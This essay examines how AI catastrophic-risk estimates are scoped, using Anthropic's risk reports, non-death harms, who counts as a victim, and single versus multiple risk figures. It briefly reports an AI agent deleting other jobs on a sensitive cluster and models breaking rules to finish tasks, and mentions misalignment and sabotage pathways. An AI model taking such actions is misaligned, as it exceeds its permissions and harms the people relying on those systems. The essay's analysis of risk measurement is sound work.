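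Past automation is evidence against the argument, since living standards rose and the vote spread while machines took over much of human work. But those machines left plenty of jobs that only people could do. If AI also leaves plenty of such jobs, the argument is much weaker, so the main disagreement is about whether AI will replace nearly all human labour, and how quickly.

Existing estimates mostly miss this kind of harm. A survey question about more than 10% of humanity dying within five years excludes it. Chin examines six catastrophic risks and finds that developers typically base their capability tests on three: weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. The other three are gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. An estimate of the marginal risk from one model would also be close to zero, since competitors' models would usually have the same effect.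 Analysts could instead track early signs, such as the share of national income that goes to wages or the share of government decisions that a person reviews.

### Harm without deaths

Suppose a government uses AI to monitor 50 million people and abolishes free elections for 20 years without killing anyone. An estimate that counts only deaths would leave this harm out. It would therefore be too low as an estimate of catastrophe in the ordinary sense of the word, even if it were accurate about deaths.

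Anthropic's threat model for automated research includes upheavals in the balance of power. Mowshowitz quotes an example from the August report, in which an authoritarian regime gains a lead in AI that makes it much better at waging war and watching its citizens. But a single rating for automated research doesn't show how Anthropic weighs lost freedom against lost lives.

An analyst who wants a single total has to convert lost political freedom into deaths. For example, 50 million people might lose a billion person-years of political freedom between them. If a year without freedom is as bad as losing 1% of a year of life, that equals 10 million lost years of life, or 250,000 deaths at 40 years per death. If the right figure is 20%, it equals 5 million deaths. The 20-fold difference comes entirely from a moral judgement that readers of the total would not see.

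The conversion also treats freedom as valuable only to the individuals who lose it. Damage to courts, elections or the press makes it harder for a society to correct later mistakes, including mistakes about AI. It seems better to leave such harm unconverted and report how many people it affects, how long it lasts and whether they could reverse it.

### Who counts and who bears the harm

Nearly all estimates in use count only human victims. The American state laws would presumably treat farm animals as property. If a faulty AI ventilation controller killed ten million hens worth $5 each, the loss would be $50 million, a twentieth of the laws' $1 billion threshold. The Delphi study's scale also made little allowance for harm to animals and none for harm to AI systems.

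AI systems are a harder case because nobody knows whether they can be harmed. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a model, and an analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that they can suffer as people do. The expected number of copies that can suffer is 10,000, but the actual number is either zero or a million, and no measurement supports the 1%. Adding the 10,000 to a count of human casualties could make the total depend mostly on a guess about consciousness. Analysts can leave animals and AI systems out of an estimate of human deaths without making it too low, but if they leave them out of an estimate of "total harm", they should say so.

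Even among people, a total doesn't show who bears the harm. For example, personalized deepfake pornography disproportionately targets women and girls, as Inside Privacy notes. The total can even improve while one group becomes much worse off. Suppose a hospital system with a million patients introduces an AI assistant for diagnosis, which works badly for 50,000 patients who speak a minority language:

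| Patients | Deaths a year from wrong diagnoses, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 950,000 majority-language speakers | 95 | 76 |
| 50,000 minority-language speakers | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 96 |

The assistant saves four lives a year overall, but the risk for minority-language speakers is four times as high as before. The total is correct, but the hospital needs figures for each group to decide whether to use the assistant for everyone. The Delphi researchers also asked experts who is most vulnerable to each risk, according to MIT.

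### What Anthropic leaves out, and why

Anthropic's reports make some of their exclusions explicit. The February report has four threat models. The August report has three because it treats chemical and biological weapons together. In an appendix to the February report, Anthropic says that concentrating on a few risks is a better way to develop strong safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin" over many, and that these safeguards often help against other risks.

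The company considers the size and likelihood of the potential damage, and whether AI plays a clear part beyond that of other technology. It gives lower priority to kinds of attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that. It gives more weight to threats that come with little warning, because nobody can learn to prevent those by trial and error.

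| Left out | What Anthropic does instead | Effect on the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks by people | Reports on misuse separately | Another question for each threat model; too low as a total for the company |
| Job losses | Does economic research and proposes policies | Another question, unless political breakdown follows |
| Honest mistakes | Included them in February, but not in April or August | Too low as an estimate of all the harm that models cause by themselves |
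| Future models | Counts only what present models do to them | Another question |
| Faster progress at other developers | Discusses it as a caveat, without a rating | Could be too low or too high |

#### Cyberattacks

The February report does not fully argue for leaving out cyberattacks, but its explanation for prioritizing biological weapons suggests a reason. Anthropic finds it hard to see how AI could help defenders against such weapons more than it helps attackers, "unlike in some other domains such as cyberoffense". Cyberattacks are also common, so companies can learn from each one. In its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic covers cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to judge how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of attacks.

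Mowshowitz finds the exclusion of cyberattacks odd. He understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own but thinks a risk report has to deal with them in practice. He also points out that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating because of cybersecurity incidents, although its threat models do not directly cover cybersecurity. The separate publication's list of past attacks is useful evidence, but it does not estimate the chance of a much larger one.

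#### Jobs and mistakes

A comment under *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that Anthropic's section on automated research concentrates on shifts in power and loss of control rather than on unemployment. The August report discusses the labour market in its section on the benefits of Anthropic's work, which mentions the company's economic research and policy proposals. Another comment argues that a model able to replace Anthropic's staff could also replace workers in many other jobs. If so, Anthropic's tests of how close its models are to replacing researchers are also evidence about unemployment, though the company doesn't use them that way.

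The treatment of mistakes changed between reports. In April, Anthropic excluded "honest mistakes" and deliberate misuse by people from its threat model, but still counted unintended side effects of misaligned actions. For example, accidental damage to a database can count if a model caused it by breaking a rule to finish a task.

Mowshowitz says the August threat model focuses on intentional harm, and argues that it should be broader because recent failures at OpenAI mostly involved incidental harm. But the definitions, as he paraphrases them, can include a misaligned action whether or not the harm is intended. They clearly leave out harm from a well-meaning model that lacks skill or information. He cites Nate Soares's point that such a model could be careless when it starts other AI agents or trains a new model, and so create a misaligned system without being misaligned itself.

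The August report describes an incident that shows how this gap could matter. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent deleted several other jobs there, apparently by accident. The consequences seem to have been minor, but a similar mistake by an agent managing a hospital's computers could kill people.

#### Other developers and future models

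The effect on other developers is probably the hardest omission to assess. In February, Anthropic described several ways its work could speed up its competitors. They could train models on Claude's output (*distillation*), or learn from leaks and from studying Anthropic's models. Anthropic's commercial success could also attract investment to the whole industry and increase the supply of computer chips.

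Faster progress could raise the risk by leaving less time for safety research and regulation. But Anthropic also lists ways it might lower the risk, such as by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian states or by producing advanced AI before computing power becomes so plentiful that progress is even more abrupt. The company calls these effects "meaningful caveats" to its conclusions about low risk.

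A small proportional change in a large risk can exceed all the risk that the ratings cover. Suppose Anthropic's own models add 0.1 percentage points of risk, and other developers' models carry a risk of 3%. If Anthropic's work raises that 3% by a twentieth, it adds 0.15 points, more than its own models do. If it lowers the 3% by the same amount, Anthropic's net effect is to reduce the total risk by 0.05 points. The February report is meant to cover all of Anthropic's activities, so this effect belongs within its scope, even if nobody can yet estimate it.

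Mowshowitz adds that companies push harder when they are behind, and he sees a large effect on OpenAI in particular. He thinks Anthropic should consider more carefully whether to accelerate the industry at all. He is more forgiving about the lack of forecasts for future models, because the document is already 186 pages long.

Some of Anthropic's definitions depend on its list of priority pathways. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase of the August report, misalignment is "severe" if it could contribute to a pathway on the list. Misalignment that could contribute only to a new type of harm would therefore not count as severe, even if that harm killed many people, until Anthropic added it to the list.

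The list can also get shorter. In April, Anthropic examined six pathways instead of February's eight, leaving out sabotage inside other AI companies and governments. It reasoned that few outside customers had access to Mythos Preview, so the risk from external use was small enough to ignore. Leaving out pathways can only lower the estimate, though this may have been a fair approximation. The August report examined eight pathways again.

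### One number or several?

A single number lets a regulator compare systems. A regulator with time to investigate only one of two systems has to rank them. If one causes more small accidents and the other more large ones, separate figures for each size of accident do not show which should rank higher. A regulator who sets a tolerance limit also needs a figure to compare with it. The regulator could set several limits, but would then need a rule for systems that pass some and fail others, and that rule would still produce a single verdict.

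Weighing harms against benefits also requires a total. In February, Anthropic concluded that its continued development of AI passed a "societal cost-benefit test", but it did not quantify the harms or the benefits. It was unsure whether any way of making the risk from new biological weapons very low would pass the test, because stronger filters could hold up useful medical research. Mowshowitz says the company cannot be objective about the overall conclusion. Stating the expected loss in dollars would let outsiders see how large the benefits must be to outweigh it, though it would not remove that bias.

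A single number is also harder to quote selectively. A company that publishes 12 estimates can put the most flattering one in its press release.

The main argument against a single number is that it hides uncertainty. In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk "low" but wrote about Model 2 that "we are less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports", as Axios reports. Anthropic was less confident because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in what its models can do.

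Uncertainty can change a decision even when the expected risk is the same. Suppose one system has a known 1% risk of catastrophe. Another has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of carrying a 10% risk, so its expected risk is also 1%. A test that reveals whether a system is harmless is useless for the first system, because its risk is already known. For the second, the developer could avoid the whole risk by running the test and withholding the system if it isn't harmless. A report that gives only the 1% figure for both doesn't show which one is worth testing.

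A single number can also look more precise than it is. An estimate of 1.2% suggests that the assessor can distinguish 1.2% from 1.3%, although the evidence may fit anything from 0.4% to 3%. Rounding to 1% helps a little, but a range shows the uncertainty more clearly.

A more serious problem is that developers have an incentive to leave harms out. Suppose a model has a 0.5% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, made up of 0.2 percentage points from misuse, 0.1 from misaligned actions and 0.2 from honest mistakes. If the developer stops counting honest mistakes, its figure falls to 0.3%, but the risk is still 0.5%. The more a regulator or investor relies on the figure, the more the developer gains from leaving them out.

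There is no evidence that Anthropic excluded honest mistakes to make the risk look lower. It reported a higher risk in April than in February despite the narrower scope, which counts against that motive. But outsiders cannot tell how much higher the April estimate would have been under February's definition. A developer that changes its scope should publish the estimate under both definitions at least once.

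A single number can work well for one decision if everyone involved knows what it covers. Readers of a public risk report have different decisions to make, so they need several numbers.

### A fuller report for one system

The form in the first section gave one estimate, that the invented assistant adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance that a power-grid attack kills more than 100 people in 2027. A fuller report could keep the same scope and add estimates for other sizes of loss and a longer period, with a range for each.

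| Period | Deaths in one attack | Absolute risk (range) | Marginal risk in percentage points (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | More than 10 | 3.5% (1.5–8%) | 0.5 (0.1–2) |
| 2027 | More than 100 | 1.2% (0.4–3%) | 0.2 (0.05–0.8) |
| 2027 | More than 10,000 | 0.03% (0.003–0.3%) | 0.01 (0.001–0.04) |
| 2027–2031 | More than 10 | 16% (7–34%) | 2.2 (0.4–8.5) |
| 2027–2031 | More than 100 | 5.9% (2–14%) | 1.0 (0.2–3.8) |
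| 2027–2031 | More than 10,000 | 0.15% (0.015–1.5%) | 0.05 (0.005–0.2) |

The developer believes each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The top of each marginal range for 2027 is the risk the assistant would add if its filters and monitoring did not work at all. The five-year figures assume that the yearly risks stay constant, which is doubtful because the marginal risk may shrink as competitors' products improve.

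Measured against Britain's neutral limit line for industrial accidents, used here only as an illustration, the marginal risk for 2027 is 5 times the limit at 10 deaths, 20 times at 100 and 100 times at 10,000. The original 0.2 points would not have shown a regulator that the largest of these three sizes of attack exceeds the limit by the most, even though it is the least likely.

The report would also list what the table leaves out:

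- **Accidents:** The table excludes flaws in software that the assistant writes for electricity companies. The developer has no estimate for these, so the figures are too low as a measure of the assistant's total risk to power grids.
- **Smaller losses:** Attacks that kill ten people or fewer do not appear, and neither does fraud. The developer publishes a yearly count of known cases separately.
- **Other kinds of harm:** The table counts deaths but not injuries, economic damage, or lasting harm to public institutions, such as an election that a government cancels after a blackout.
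- **Other systems:** The marginal figures leave out later versions, copies that other people have modified and any effect on how fast competitors develop their own products. The last of these could raise or lower the risk.
- **Distribution:** The figures are totals. People who rely on electrical medical equipment at home would probably die in disproportionate numbers.
- **Other victims:** The developer has not estimated harm to animals or to AI systems.

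Journalists will probably still quote one figure from such a report. The developer can make that figure less likely to mislead by stating its scope in the same sentence: "In 2027, the assistant adds between 0.05 and 0.8 percentage points to the chance of a deliberate attack on a power grid that kills more than 100 people."
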